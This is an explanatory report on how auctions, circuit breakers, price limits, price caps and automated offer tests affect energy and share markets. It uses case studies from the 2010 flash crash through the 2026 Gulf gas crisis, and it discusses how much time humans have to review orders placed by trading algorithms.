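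The volatility result depends on the comparison with Hong Kong. Volatility in Taiwan fell by only about 5.5%, and most of the 18% comes from a 12.5% rise in Hong Kong. The depth figures are easier to reconcile, because Citadel Securities counted shares at five price levels, while Indriawan and colleagues counted only those at the best price and found a small, statistically weak decline. Their evidence on trading costs is more convincing, because they matched individual shares and excluded the start of the pandemic.

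Longer intervals between auctions can also reduce market quality. Twu and Wang (2018), in *Call auction frequency and market quality*, found that market quality improved overall when Taiwan shortened its interval from 25 seconds to five between 2010 and 2014.

### Germany's quarter-hour auction

Electricity auctions take place hours apart and bring together buyers and sellers who might otherwise not find each other in a thin market. The auctions Budish and colleagues proposed have a different purpose.

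German firms have to balance their positions in every quarter-hour, but in 2014 they could trade only whole hours in the day-ahead auction. Suppose a solar farm expects to produce 10, 20, 30 and 40 MW in the four quarters of a morning hour. If it sells the average, 25 MW, for the whole hour, it will be 15 MW short in the first quarter and 5 MW short in the second, then have a surplus of 5 MW in the third and 15 MW in the fourth.

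Firms used to trade such differences continuously from 16:00 on the day before delivery. In December 2014, EPEX added an auction at 15:00 for all 96 quarter-hours of the next day.

In *Intraday Markets for Power* (2016), Neuhoff, Ritter and colleagues compared 90 days before the change with 90 days from early January 2015. They selected 1,288 quarter-hours with similar wind, solar output and demand so that weather differences would not distort the result. Two of the four authors worked for EPEX, which ran the auction.

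Total trading volume doubled for quarter-hours that firms had traded little, and rose by 20–30% for the others. The auction was also much deeper than the continuous market. The continuous order book rarely held more than 1.5 gigawatts (GW) of offers for any quarter-hour, even counting the most expensive. The auction attracted an average of 4 GW, rising to about 5 GW from March 2015.

The pricing rule probably explains much of this difference. Suppose a plant can produce at €40 per MWh and the market price turns out to be €60. In the auction, its owner can offer the plant's full output at €40 and still receive €60. In continuous trading, an offer at €40 earns only €40, so the owner has to guess the market price and may hold back some output in case the price rises.

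Prices also varied less in the first hours of continuous trading after the auction in seven of the nine comparisons that Neuhoff and colleagues made. Both exceptions were for power for delivery at 18:00. The auction gave traders a common starting price, so they had less to discover by trial and error.

The study found no clear change in trading volume during the last three hours before delivery. This is plausible, because firms in those hours trade mainly on new forecasts and plant failures, which come too late for an auction held the previous afternoon. After a large failure, traders reportedly often negotiated directly with each other instead of using the exchange.

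Neuhoff and colleagues also questioned whether faster trading benefited the market. The number of trading programs connected to EPEX had almost doubled, but the spread had not narrowed. Interruptions to the continuous trading platform had become more common as the number of orders grew. Auctions are easier for an exchange to run because its computers have a fixed period to calculate the result.

### Europe-wide auctions since 2024

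Three Europe-wide intraday auctions have run since 13 June 2024. Two take place the day before delivery, at 15:00 and 22:00, and the third at 10:00 on the day itself, for delivery from noon onwards.

These auctions can also put a price on the right to send power across borders. In continuous trading, the first firm to make a cross-border trade gets the transmission capacity for free. If a German buyer would gain €5 per MWh from importing power and a French buyer would gain €20, the German buyer gets the capacity if it is a millisecond faster. An auction would give it to the French buyer, whose trade is worth more.

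Most published comparisons of auctions with continuous intraday trading use data from before 2024, so they offer only indirect evidence on the new auctions. Kuppelwieser and Wozabal (2021), in *Liquidity Costs on Intraday Power Markets*, compared the intraday auctions Italy then used with continuous trading in Germany. Trading was cheaper overall in Italy, but costs there rose in the later auctions. German costs fell as delivery approached and ended up below those of the last Italian auction for the same products.

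Graf, Kuppelwieser and Wozabal, in *Frequent Auctions for Intraday Electricity Markets* (2024), compared actual German trading with simulated auctions. They argue that frequent auctions could reduce trading costs and make prices less noisy, but continuous trading tended to produce higher volumes. Such a simulation cannot fully show how firms would change their bids under new rules.

The European auctions have not displaced continuous trading. Hirsch and colleagues write that the continuous market is still the most important wholesale market for batteries in many countries. In their view, its advantage is that firms can react to news immediately, although liquidity is lower.

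### What a slower battery loses

Schaurecker and colleagues measured how much that immediacy is worth to a battery owner. They simulated trading with a 10 MW battery that could store 10 MWh, using every order for hourly products on EPEX's German intraday market in 2021. The trading program recalculated its best trades at different intervals, and each calculation took effect after a technical delay of about 0.2 seconds.

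| How often the program recalculates | Profit for the year | Loss compared with the fastest |
|---|---|---|
| At every relevant change in the order book | €349,000 | – |
| Once a minute | about €306,000 | about 12% |
| Once an hour | €221,000 | about 37% |

A program that recalculated every 15 minutes earned about as much as one that followed a schedule based on day-ahead prices. Even the fastest program missed about 7% of its orders, because other traders had taken or withdrawn the offers during the 0.2 seconds. Correcting these misses reduced its profit by 6–7%.

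The study's figures suggest that if a trader approved the battery's plan once a minute, the owner would lose roughly €43,000 a year in trading profit and need more than four employees to cover the post day and night. The loss would probably be larger in practice, because the simulated program acts within a fraction of a second, while offers could disappear during the trader's review. This makes little commercial sense for a single battery earning €349,000. A company with a hundred batteries could spread the wages across them, but the trader would have much more to review.

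However, these figures measure what one owner loses by being slower than everyone else, not what the market would lose if everyone slowed down. When the simulated battery waits a minute, faster competitors take the best offers. If an auction made all firms wait, those offers would still be available, and part of the profit that the slow battery loses in the simulation would not go to its competitors.

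The simulation also assumes that other traders would not have reacted to the battery's orders. It covers a single year, and profits rose sharply from October, probably because volatile gas prices made electricity prices more extreme. The percentages could be quite different in a calmer year.

### Time for a person to review an order

Speed bumps and frequent batch auctions are much too short for human review. The table compares them with 30 seconds, an optimistic estimate of the time a trader needs to take over from a faulty program.

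| Design | Delay or interval | Compared with 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| IEX speed bump | 350 microseconds | About 86,000 times shorter |
| ICE speed bump | 3 milliseconds | 10,000 times shorter |
| Taiwan's auctions until 2020 | 5 seconds | 6 times shorter |
| European intraday auctions | 7 hours from the first to the second, 12 to the third | 840 to 1,440 times longer |

Millisecond delays change which machine wins a trade, but they are too short for a person to review an order. In the earlier example, a three-millisecond delay on every order would not help the trader stop the faulty battery program. The program would still send ten orders a second, and each would arrive three milliseconds later. By contrast, a pause that an exchange triggers after a large price move can last for minutes.

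Auctions held hours apart leave time for a person to check a firm's bids. But a program can keep revising those bids until the deadline, so a person might approve a bid at 21:50 that the program replaces at 21:59. A firm that wants a person to check its final bids has to freeze them before the deadline and rely on slightly older forecasts. If it froze them 30 minutes early, a trader would have just under 19 seconds to check each of the day's 96 quarter-hours. That is enough time to notice an unusual total or a misplaced zero, but not to redo the calculation behind each bid. Kinect's error in the Finnish day-ahead auction showed that having enough time does not guarantee a check.

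The harder problem is that, without continuous trading, firms could not trade between auctions. The last auction for the 18:00 hour, for example, takes place at 10:00. If a power plant failed at 16:00, its owner could not replace the missing power on the exchange, and the grid operator might have to cover the shortfall. Neuhoff and colleagues warn that too few auctions would delay the adjustments that firms make when forecasts change.

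More frequent auctions would reduce this delay but also shorten the time for review. Suppose auctions took place every 30 minutes and firms froze their bids five minutes before each one. A trader would have five minutes to check the bids, enough for a few large orders. News arriving at a random moment would wait an average of 15 minutes for the next freeze, and the auction would clear five minutes later, for an average delay of 20 minutes. That would matter little at noon for power delivered in the evening, but at 17:20 it would use up half the time left before 18:00.

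## Trading halts and price limits

Unlike speed bumps and auctions, which slow trading all the time, a circuit breaker pauses trading or rejects orders only when the price moves too far too fast. Some pauses last long enough for people to find out what has happened. Most of the evidence on circuit breakers comes from share markets, where nobody has to deliver anything while trading is stopped.

### How a circuit breaker works

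The exchange sets a band around a reference price, such as the price of the last trade or an average over the past few minutes. If an order would trade outside the band, the exchange pauses the market. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders, but nothing trades. The exchange then restarts the market with an auction.

Suppose the reference price of a TTF gas future for next month is €50 per MWh and the band is 5% either way, from €47.50 to €52.50. A faulty program tries to sell 400 MW at any price. Buyers have placed bids for 100 MW each at €49.50, €48.60 and €47.80, and for 150 MW at €46.90. The program sells 300 MW to the first three. The next sale would be at €46.90, below the band, so the exchange pauses trading for two minutes with 100 MW still unsold.

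During the pause, new buyers bid for 60 MW at €49.20 and 90 MW at €48.80. Another firm offers to sell 80 MW for at least €48.80. The exchange then looks for the price at which the most gas would trade.

| Price | Buyers would take | Sellers would supply | Amount traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| €49.20 | 60 MW | 180 MW | 60 MW |
| €48.80 | 150 MW | 180 MW | 150 MW |
| €46.90 | 300 MW | 100 MW | 100 MW |

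The auction clears at €48.80. The program's last 100 MW sells for €1.90 per MWh more than it would have without the pause. Over a 30-day month, 100 MW amounts to 72,000 MWh, so the pause saves the owner €136,800. The owner's staff could also have used the two-minute pause to cancel the order.

The pause helped because the fall was a mistake, and other traders were willing to pay more once they had time to respond. If the price had fallen because a war was ending, those traders might not have bid. The last 100 MW would then still have sold at €46.90, two minutes later.

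Whether a circuit breaker catches a price movement also depends on how often the exchange updates the reference price. With a 5% band and an update every minute, the price could fall by 4% a minute for ten minutes, losing a third of its value, without causing a pause. A reference price fixed for the day would catch this fall, but it would also interrupt slow movements that reflect real news.

Some exchanges use price limits instead of pauses. They reject orders outside a set price range but let trading continue within it. But if everyone believes gas is worth less than the lower limit, nobody will buy at the permitted prices, and trading stops even though the market is officially open.

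### Seconds or minutes

Pauses range from a few seconds to the rest of the day. By the optimistic estimate used earlier, a trader needs thirty seconds to take over from a faulty program, so the shortest pauses are probably too short for a person to use.

| Circuit breaker | Length of pause | Who has time to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Stop logic at CME, the US futures exchange | 5 seconds in 2010 | Programs, and people who have already decided what to do |
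| CME's dynamic circuit breakers | 2 minutes | A trader who is watching the market |
| Pauses in single US shares | 5 minutes | A trader and a risk manager |
| First halt of the whole US share market | 15 minutes | Senior managers, exchanges and regulators |

Longer halts also do more harm. A firm that urgently needs to reduce its risk can't do so until trading resumes, and it may try to act before the halt begins.

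### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

The best-known success of a short trading pause came during the US "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Share prices were already falling when a fund manager's algorithm began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index. It sold about 35,000 of them, worth $1.9 billion, between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. Over the same period, investors reducing their positions sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while those building positions bought only about 50,000, according to the regulators' joint report, quoted by Mother Jones (2010).

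At 2:45:28, CME's stop logic paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. This control was designed to interrupt cascades of stop-loss orders, which automatically sell once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down to the next trader's level and trigger another sale. The pause began when these orders would have traded too far below the current price (IFM, 2011). Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, which gave buyers a chance to match the waiting sell orders.

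The price stabilised when trading resumed at 2:45:33. The E-mini recovered first, followed by SPY, a large fund that tracks the same index, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. In slides from a meeting of the two regulators, published by the SEC (2010), the rebound also starts at the pause. CME Group (2010) said the pause let traders supply the orders that led to the recovery.

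The timing supports CME's account, but this is a single case, and CME was defending its own system. According to FIA, CFTC staff found that the spread quickly returned to normal, but that the order book remained much thinner than before the pause. In many individual shares, which had no such pause, the worst disruption came after 2:45, and some traded at one cent.

The five-second pause was too short for anyone to investigate. The fund manager's algorithm kept selling until 2:51, so its owner did not use the pause to switch it off. The pause gave other programs and prepared traders time to place orders. That may have been enough, since no major news justified the sudden fall. An official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after a major news event, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

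### Too many halts at once

After the flash crash, US regulators introduced trading pauses for individual shares. The rules in force in 2015 set a price band for each share around a reference price, calculated from trades over the previous five minutes. If the share stayed at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in it stopped for five minutes.

On the morning of 24 August 2015, share prices fell sharply after heavy losses in China. In *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), SEC staff counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and exchange-traded products, an average of almost three each. Most of these products were funds that hold a collection of shares and trade like a single share.

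The halts made the funds harder to price, which shows how a rule that makes sense for one share can cause trouble when it applies to hundreds of related ones. Suppose a fund holds 100 shares and trading in 20 of them stops. A market maker no longer knows exactly what the fund is worth and can't sell those 20 shares to protect itself after buying the fund, so it offers a much lower price or withdraws. If the fund's own price then drops out of its band, trading in the fund stops too.

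Energy markets have similar links. The value of a gas-fired power plant's output depends on the prices of electricity, gas and emission allowances. If only gas futures stop trading, the plant's owner can still sell its future electricity but can't fix the cost of its fuel.

*How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019), by Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath, examines the pauses introduced after the flash crash. It uses detailed Nasdaq order-book data to compare paused shares with similar shares that kept trading. Pauses tended to interrupt price trends and helped the market find a new price. But volatility and bid-ask spreads increased afterwards, so the pauses did not calm trading. Traders also behaved differently when they expected a pause.

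Pauses may still be useful despite these results, because a pause can correct a wrong price even if it leaves traders unsure about the next one. But the wider spread raises costs for a supplier that must trade as soon as the market reopens.

### Selling before the doors close

China introduced a circuit breaker for its whole share market at the start of 2016. If the CSI 300 index fell or rose by 5%, trading would stop for 15 minutes. At 7%, it would stop for the rest of the day.

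On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell by 5%. The fall reached 7% within minutes of trading resuming. The same thing happened on 7 January, when trading ended for the day less than half an hour after it began. The authorities suspended the rule from the next day.

Many observers blamed the magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt and so make the halt more likely. Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing model how this could happen among rational investors in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024).

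In the model, optimistic investors borrow from pessimistic ones to buy extra shares. While the market is open, optimists can sell as the price falls and repay their loans in time. During a halt they cannot sell, so a large fall could leave them owing more than their shares are worth. Optimists therefore want to repay their loans before trading stops.

Suppose an optimist and a pessimist each have €100. The optimist borrows €50 from the pessimist and owns €150 of shares, while the pessimist owns €50 of shares. To repay the loan before a halt, the optimist must sell €50 of shares to the pessimist. If the pessimist thinks a share is worth €92 and the optimist thinks it is worth €100, the price might normally be €97. As a halt approaches, the price has to fall towards €92 to attract the only buyer. If trading halts at €93, this selling could trigger the halt without any new bad news.

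The model predicts that the possibility of a halt lowers prices and makes them more volatile, and that the chance of reaching the threshold increases as the price approaches it. Volatility increases more when pessimists own a small part of the market's wealth, because prices then normally reflect the optimists' view and have further to fall.

The investors in this model trade to share risk and never send orders by mistake, so the model shows a cost of circuit breakers but leaves out one of their main benefits, stopping errors. China's experience fits the model but does not prove it, because investors had other reasons to sell. The yuan was weakening, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire.

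The United States had a different experience in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Its market-wide circuit breaker stops trading for 15 minutes after a 7% fall in the S&P 500 and again after a 13% fall. The breaker stopped trading on four days that month, but the index never fell far enough to trigger a second halt on the same day. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group, which included exchanges and trading firms, concluded in 2021 that the halts had helped calm the market and found no significant magnet effect.

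The gap between the thresholds may explain part of the difference. After China's first halt, another fall of two percentage points was enough to end trading for the day. In the United States, the index has to fall another six points after the first halt to trigger a second 15-minute halt. So Chinese investors had much more reason to sell as soon as the market reopened.

In energy markets, traders could also rush to buy before a halt, because a supplier that has promised gas to its customers still needs to get it when the price is rising.

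### Natural gas in 2011 and oil in 2020

US natural gas futures had a small flash crash on 8 June 2011. In quiet evening trading, the price fell by about 8% within seconds and soon recovered. The market data firm Nanex found that the price had been moving up and down in regular, growing swings just before the fall. This suggests that programs were reacting to each other, though it does not identify them. The fall was over too quickly for a human supervisor to intervene, so only an automatic control could have limited it.

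The collapse of US crude oil futures on 20 April 2020 was much slower. The May contract fell from $17.73 a barrel to settle at −$37.63, according to the CFTC (2020). The contract expired the next day, and anyone still holding it then would have to take delivery of oil at Cushing, Oklahoma. The pandemic had cut demand, and there was hardly any storage left to rent. A trader who sold one standard contract of 1,000 barrels at the settlement price had to pay the buyer $37,630.

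CME's controls worked as designed. They included dynamic circuit breakers, which respond to large moves over a longer period, and velocity logic, which responds to very rapid ones. Both were triggered that day, as commissioner Rostin Behnam noted in a statement published by the CFTC. But the CFTC's *Interim Staff Report* (2020) found that the price moves were exceptionally large and fast despite these pauses, particularly between 1:00 p.m. and the settlement at 2:30 p.m., according to an extract on Jim Hamilton's blog (2020).

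Traders therefore had some time to think, unlike in 2011, and could have called their managers, brokers or storage companies. But extra time helps in energy markets only if people can do something useful with it, and a pause did not add storage capacity. A trader without storage still had to find a buyer before the contract expired.

The reason the price fell so far is less clear. Weber (2020) reported that CFTC staff described the economic background and that day's trading but did not judge whether anyone had traded improperly or whether the market's design should change. Berkovitz (2020), in *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding the CFTC Staff Report*, called the report "incomplete and inadequate" because it did not determine the cause. Without knowing the cause, nobody can say whether longer pauses would have produced a better price.

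Behnam opposed the CFTC's general principles for exchanges and connected them with the events of April 2020. Those events show that trading halts and price limits do not guarantee an orderly market, but they do not show that Behnam's preferred rules would have worked better.

### Europe's emergency volatility rule

In 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, European gas prices rose above €300 per MWh. Sudden price jumps caused problems even for firms with enough gas, because exchanges required more collateral for their futures. A power producer that had sold its output in advance could need large amounts of cash within a day.

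The Council of the EU responded in December 2022 with Regulation (EU) 2022/2576, a temporary emergency measure. Exchanges had to introduce a mechanism against excessive price movements within the day by 31 January 2023. The mechanism covered electricity and gas derivatives with maturities of up to 12 months.

Each exchange had to set an upper and a lower limit around a reference price and refuse to execute orders outside them. It took the first reference price from the opening of trading and had to update it at regular intervals. Exchanges could adapt their existing circuit breakers to meet the requirement.

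The regulation left each exchange to choose the width of the limits and the length of the intervals according to how easily the product traded and how much its price normally varied. This avoided a single number that might suit TTF futures but not a rarely traded power contract. It also meant that two exchanges could both comply while one stopped far more price movements than the other.

People controlled the mechanism mainly by choosing its settings beforehand. It did not require a person to approve a trade outside the limits or to decide when the limits should move. MiFID II has a separate, permanent requirement that exchanges be able to halt or restrict trading after a significant price movement.

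### The gas price cap

In the same month, the Council adopted a much more controversial measure, Regulation (EU) 2022/2578. It created the "market correction mechanism", usually called the gas price cap, which applied from 15 February 2023 to 31 January 2025. Unlike a circuit breaker, which gives a market time to find a new price, the cap would have kept the price of TTF futures below a certain level for weeks.

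The cap would take effect if two conditions were met for three working days in a row. The price of the TTF future for the next month had to be above €180 per MWh, and it had to be more than €35 above a reference price for liquefied natural gas (LNG), which reaches Europe by ship. The reference price came from several international price assessments. Exchanges would then have to reject orders above this limit:

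maximum price = LNG reference price or €145, whichever is higher, + €35

For example, the rule would have treated these prices as follows:

| TTF price for three days | LNG reference price | Cap takes effect? | Maximum price |
|---|---|---|---|
| €190 | €150 | Yes | €185 |
| €190 | €130 | Yes | €180 |
| €210 | €180 | No, the gap is only €30 | None |
| €170 | €120 | No, TTF is below €180 | None |

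The cap was linked to LNG prices so that European buyers could still compete for shipments. If Asian buyers pushed the LNG price to €200, the European maximum would rise to €235. The cap would take effect automatically and stay in force for at least 20 working days, but the European Commission could suspend it if it endangered gas supplies or financial stability. This put people on the loop, with days rather than seconds to intervene.

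Supporters of the cap wanted to prevent another rise like that of August 2022, when TTF prices went far above world LNG prices. Opponents feared that sellers would send their gas elsewhere, or that firms would trade privately or outside the EU, where the cap did not apply. The exchange operator ICE prepared for trading to move outside the EU by opening a parallel market for TTF futures in London in February 2023.

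In January 2023, before the cap began to apply, ACER and ESMA reported no significant effects that they could clearly attribute to its adoption. ESMA warned in a later assessment that this could change abruptly if the cap looked likely to take effect. Traders might move their business elsewhere, and clearing houses, which guarantee trades on exchanges, might find it harder to manage their risks. This resembles the magnet effect, because the rule could change people's behaviour before it stopped any trades.

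The cap was never triggered. Prices had fallen well below €180 before it started and stayed there until it expired, so there is little evidence of what would have happened in a crisis. Mild weather, lower demand and more LNG imports are a simpler explanation for the low prices than the cap, so the low prices don't show that it worked.

### Gas prices in the 2026 Gulf crisis

The next crisis came a year after the cap expired. The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, nearly stopped shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's LNG. On 2 March, Qatar stopped producing LNG after attacks on its plants. The TTF price rose by more than 50% during the day and ended 39% higher, according to HNGN's *Qatar LNG Halt Triggers 70% Spike in European Gas Prices* (2026).

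Prices then reacted sharply to political statements. On 10 March, TTF futures fell by up to 17% after President Trump suggested the war would soon end, their largest intraday fall since 2023 (Hammer, in *Trump sorgt für Entspannungssignal*). Later that month, they dropped from €62.85 to as low as €54.10 when Trump postponed strikes on Iranian power plants, according to cash.ch's *Gaspreise sinken, da Trump Angriffe auf Kraftwerke im Iran verschiebt*.

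In October the European gas price passed €100 for the first time since 2022 (Euronews, *European gas price crosses €100 for first time since 2022 crisis*, 2026). In *TTF forensics* (2026), the journalist Seb Kennedy reconstructed the following week minute by minute and found that the December contract lost €8.40 in seven minutes on 3 November, within minutes of news about diplomacy. That fall was almost as large as the whole range, €30 to €40, in which the TTF price had mostly stayed in 2024 and 2025.

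The contract had closed the previous day at roughly €95, so the fall was about 9%. If it was evenly spread over the seven minutes, the price fell about 1.3% a minute. A 5% band would not have paused trading if the exchange had updated the reference price every minute. If the reference price had stayed the same for ten minutes, trading would have paused about halfway through the fall.

No public count exists of how often circuit breakers stopped TTF trading during the crisis. Kennedy does not mention any halts, and the EU's main review of gas markets that year gives no figures for them. The large price swings therefore cannot show whether the controls failed, worked briefly or were never triggered. Exchanges could settle this by publishing the time and length of each halt, along with prices before and after it.

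The problem is harder because gas prices can fall together with oil prices. Kennedy found that the sharpest falls in gas came in the same minutes as falls in Brent crude, the international oil benchmark. On 4 November, gas lost another €3 while Brent fell by 4.8%. If only gas trading had been halted, traders would have watched oil prices move and prepared to sell gas when trading reopened. TTF futures also trade on several exchanges, so traders could switch to another if only one halted trading.

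Traders stayed in the market despite the volatility. ICE traded a record 79.3 million TTF contracts in the first half of 2026, 30% more than a year earlier, according to Energy Intelligence (2026). In 2022, by contrast, trading became much more difficult as prices rose.

### Did algorithms cause the swings?

In ntv's *Ob die Gerüchte überhaupt Sinn ergeben, ist für den Algorithmus total egal* (2026), the energy expert Tobias Federico argued that algorithms were behind the price swings because they trade automatically on social media posts, whether or not the rumours make sense. He said consumers were paying for the swings. The news service Montel found that TTF volatility had more than doubled since the start of the war and attributed this mainly to algorithms, according to pv magazine's *Montel* (2026).

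The reactions were so fast that programs were probably involved. Programs that use similar signals may all sell together. But a fast reaction is not necessarily mistaken. A ceasefire would make LNG deliveries more likely, so the price should fall when peace becomes more probable.

The broader price rise also had physical causes. ACER's *Key developments in European gas wholesale markets (winter 2025-2026)* (2026) links the price peaks in March to attacks on energy facilities, and reports that European gas stores ended the winter less than 30% full. Kennedy (2026), in *This ain’t no bubble*, found that investment funds sold for six weeks while the price rose to €80. This counts against the idea that speculative buying by funds drove the rise. It does not rule out algorithms as a cause of swings that lasted minutes, because a fund can be a net seller over six weeks while programs buy and sell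 thousands of times a day.

A quick return to the earlier price would be one sign of overreaction. In September, TTF fell by 8% to €73 in a day after Trump spoke of possibly meeting Iran's president, and three days later it had recovered only to €75 (Kennedy, 2026, *Halfway to reality*). Warmer weather forecasts and better supplies from Norway had also contributed to the fall. In November, the price recovered from €84 to about €90 in about a day, but on 3 December it was again around €84, according to TradingPedia's *EU Gas Drops ~4% Below €84 as LNG Supply Eases Risk* (2026). These figures suggest some overreaction but do not separate it from the effects of later news.

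The EU's Gas Market Task Force, which brought together the Commission, ACER and ESMA, reviewed published research on algorithms in *Ensuring well-functioning gas markets* (European Commission, June 2026). It did not test how algorithms affected trading during the Gulf crisis. It noted that algorithms can make trading easier and help prices reflect new information, but it also listed risks, including collusion and trading that no longer reflects supply and demand. It described the discussion as "not conclusive" and called for continued monitoring and more exchange of data between regulators.

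This leaves Federico's claim plausible but unproven. To test it, regulators would need to identify which orders came from algorithms, match them with the times of headlines and see whether prices moved further than the news justified. Some of the data should already exist for TTF futures, in the order records that high-frequency traders must keep. Judging whether prices moved too far would be the hardest step, because nobody knows exactly how much a rumour of peace should change the price of gas.

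Even if algorithms did amplify the swings, longer halts would not necessarily be the solution. A pause might let people check whether a rumour is true, but confirming a diplomatic report can take hours, and a supplier that needs gas might prefer an uncertain price to no market at all.

### Should spot markets have circuit breakers?

The EU's volatility rule and price cap applied to derivatives. A separate debate concerns spot markets, where firms trade gas and electricity for delivery within hours or days. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness proposed a single EU rulebook for energy trading, with limits on the size of firms' positions and "dynamic caps" on prices. Draghi was concerned that the structure of gas markets and the behaviour of traders could amplify shocks. When the European Commission consulted on extending financial market rules to spot trading, it also asked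 about circuit breakers, which Draghi's proposal did not specifically mention.

The consultation ran from February to April 2025 and drew 94 responses, 12 of them from public authorities and market regulators. The vast majority of respondents, including regulators, opposed circuit breakers for spot markets. They argued that these would artificially restrict price movements and distort prices, and could create risks for the whole system. Respondents also objected to position limits, because firms need to be able to meet physical demand. In its summary, the task force applies this objection to circuit breakers as well.

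Trading firms have an interest in avoiding new rules, and the consultation took place before the Gulf crisis. But the regulators among the respondents had no such commercial interest, and the physical argument is strong, because a supplier that is short of electricity for this evening cannot wait until tomorrow, as a buyer of gas futures often can.

A halt could quickly become a problem in Germany's intraday market. For power delivered from 18:00, nationwide trading ends at 17:30 and local trading at 17:55. If a power plant failed at 17:20 and the price jumped, a ten-minute halt starting then would take up all the time left for nationwide trading.

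| Halt starting at 17:20 | Share of remaining nationwide trading time lost | Share of remaining local trading time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Less than 1% | Less than 1% |
| 2 minutes | 20% | About 6% |
| 15 minutes | All of it | About 43% |

A 15-minute halt would give managers time to confer but would end nationwide trading for that hour. The plant's owner would have to find replacement power locally or leave the shortage to the grid operator. A halt would also delay the response of other producers and battery owners, who learn from the price jump that their power is needed.

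For the same reason, EU electricity law lets exchanges set a maximum price only if it is high enough not to restrict trade unnecessarily and rises automatically when prices are expected to reach it. After the French day-ahead price came close to the €3,000 limit in April 2022, the limit rose to €4,000 the following month. The gas price cap, by contrast, was meant to stop trades that firms would otherwise have made.

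There is still a case for short pauses. If a faulty program empties an order book at noon, a two-minute pause in trading contracts for evening delivery would cost other firms little and could stop a very expensive mistake. Some spot exchanges already restrict sudden price changes, and traders told the Dutch regulator that these limits curb loops between algorithms. An exchange could use longer pauses when delivery is many hours away and shorten or remove them closer to delivery. Traders would then have the least protection when they are busiest, but a halt could also do the most damage then.

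Gas markets could pause for longer than electricity markets because the gas network is less sensitive to short imbalances. Even so, the task force did not propose new controls on spot gas trading, citing the existing rules, the consultation responses and the imminence of physical delivery in these markets. Suspending an entire electricity market is a larger task, because someone must then decide which plants run and what they are paid.

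## Human review of offers, prices and dispatch in electricity markets

The software that chooses which power plants run and sets prices in many US electricity markets also tests offers for market power, which is a seller's ability to push up the price because buyers cannot manage without its supply. People review the offers that the software cannot assess, and sometimes take over when its results stop making sense.

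### From offers to a price

A plant's owner tells the grid operator how much power the plant can produce and at what price. For each five-minute period, the operator's software forecasts demand and checks how much power the transmission lines can carry. It then tests the offers for market power and replaces any that fail. An optimisation program finds the cheapest combination of plants that meets demand without overloading a line, and the operator sends each plant its instructions. The price at each place is the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour there, so it can be low in a windy region and high in a city when the line between them is full.

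Suppose a city needs 200 MW more than the lines into it can carry. Three local plants with different owners could supply the shortfall. The owners of plants A and C offer their power at cost, but the owner of plant B asks for eight times its cost.

| Plant | Available | Cost per MWh | Offer per MWh | Output with B's own offer | Output after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 MW | $40 | $40 | 120 MW | 120 MW |
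| B | 150 MW | $50 | $400 | 30 MW | 80 MW |
| C | 50 MW | $90 | $90 | 50 MW | 0 MW |
| Local price | | | | $400 | $50 |

The software first tests whether the city could meet its demand without plant B. It could not, because A and C can supply only 170 MW. The software then compares B's offer with its reference level, an estimate of the plant's cost, which is $50. Suppose the market's rules allow an offer to be up to $100 above that level and to raise the price by up to $100. B's offer is $350 above its reference level, so it fails the first limit. Finally, the software recalculates the price with B's offer at $50. The price falls by $350, so the offer fails the second limit too, and the software replaces it with the $50 reference level.

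Over five minutes, the local plants produce 16.7 MWh, for which buyers pay $833 instead of $6,667. Production costs also fall by $2,000 an hour because plant B now runs instead of the more expensive plant C.

Markets in New York, New England and the Midwest compare offers with reference levels in roughly this way. PJM, which runs the largest US market, tests whether it could still meet demand without the supplier being tested and the two largest other suppliers. In the example, all three owners would fail that test, but only B's offer would change, since the other two owners' offers already match their costs. These tests are designed to catch prices that are too high, so they would not have caught Kinect Energy's mistaken offer in Finland, which was far too large and far too cheap.

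### Why software does the checking

Five-minute pricing produces 288 prices a day for each location. According to FERC's *Offer Caps in Markets Operated by Regional Transmission Organizations* (2016), PJM's independent market monitor, which checks offers and prices, said that reviewing cost-based offers meant processing data from about 420 gas-fired plants and 35 gas trading points. Checking each of those plants for each price would mean more than 120,000 checks a day. A person who spent a minute on each would finish five before the next price was due. A person could review the offers later, but only after the plants had run and buyers had used the power.

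The automatic test depends on an accurate estimate of cost. Suppose the price of gas jumps and plant B's cost rises to $170 per MWh, but the software still uses $50. If the owner offers the power at $170, the offer is $120 above the reference level and raises the price by $120, so the software replaces it with $50. Plant B then produces 80 MW at a loss of $120 per MWh, or $9,600 an hour, although its owner did nothing wrong.

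The remaining human review consists mainly of keeping these estimates up to date. In the Midwest, according to comments that FERC summarised in 2016, the monitor Potomac Economics calculated costs the day before delivery and raised them if gas prices rose significantly during the day. An owner who needed a further increase had to provide evidence, and the monitor could refuse. New York's software accepted increases automatically up to a threshold, and the owner had to keep documents for a later check. In PJM, owners calculated their own cost-based offers. The monitor could verify them and report violations to FERC but could not tell an owner what to offer.

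Under the Midwestern approach, a person reviews unusual requests. New York's approach is faster, but a mistaken or dishonest increase can affect prices before anyone reads the documents.

### Verifying costs above $1,000

The need for review is greatest when prices are extreme. Most US operators used to reject all offers above $1,000 per MWh. A gas plant that burns 10 million British thermal units (MMBtu) per MWh has fuel costs of $1,000 per MWh when gas costs $100 per MMBtu, which is rare but possible in a severe cold spell. In January 2014, PJM had to ask FERC for permission to compensate plants whose costs had exceeded the limit.

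FERC's Order 831, issued in 2016, lets plants offer above $1,000 if their costs justify it. The grid operator or market monitor must verify those costs before the offer can set the price. Even a verified offer cannot set a price above $2,000, but the plant's owner can recover higher costs through uplift, a payment that buyers fund outside the market price.

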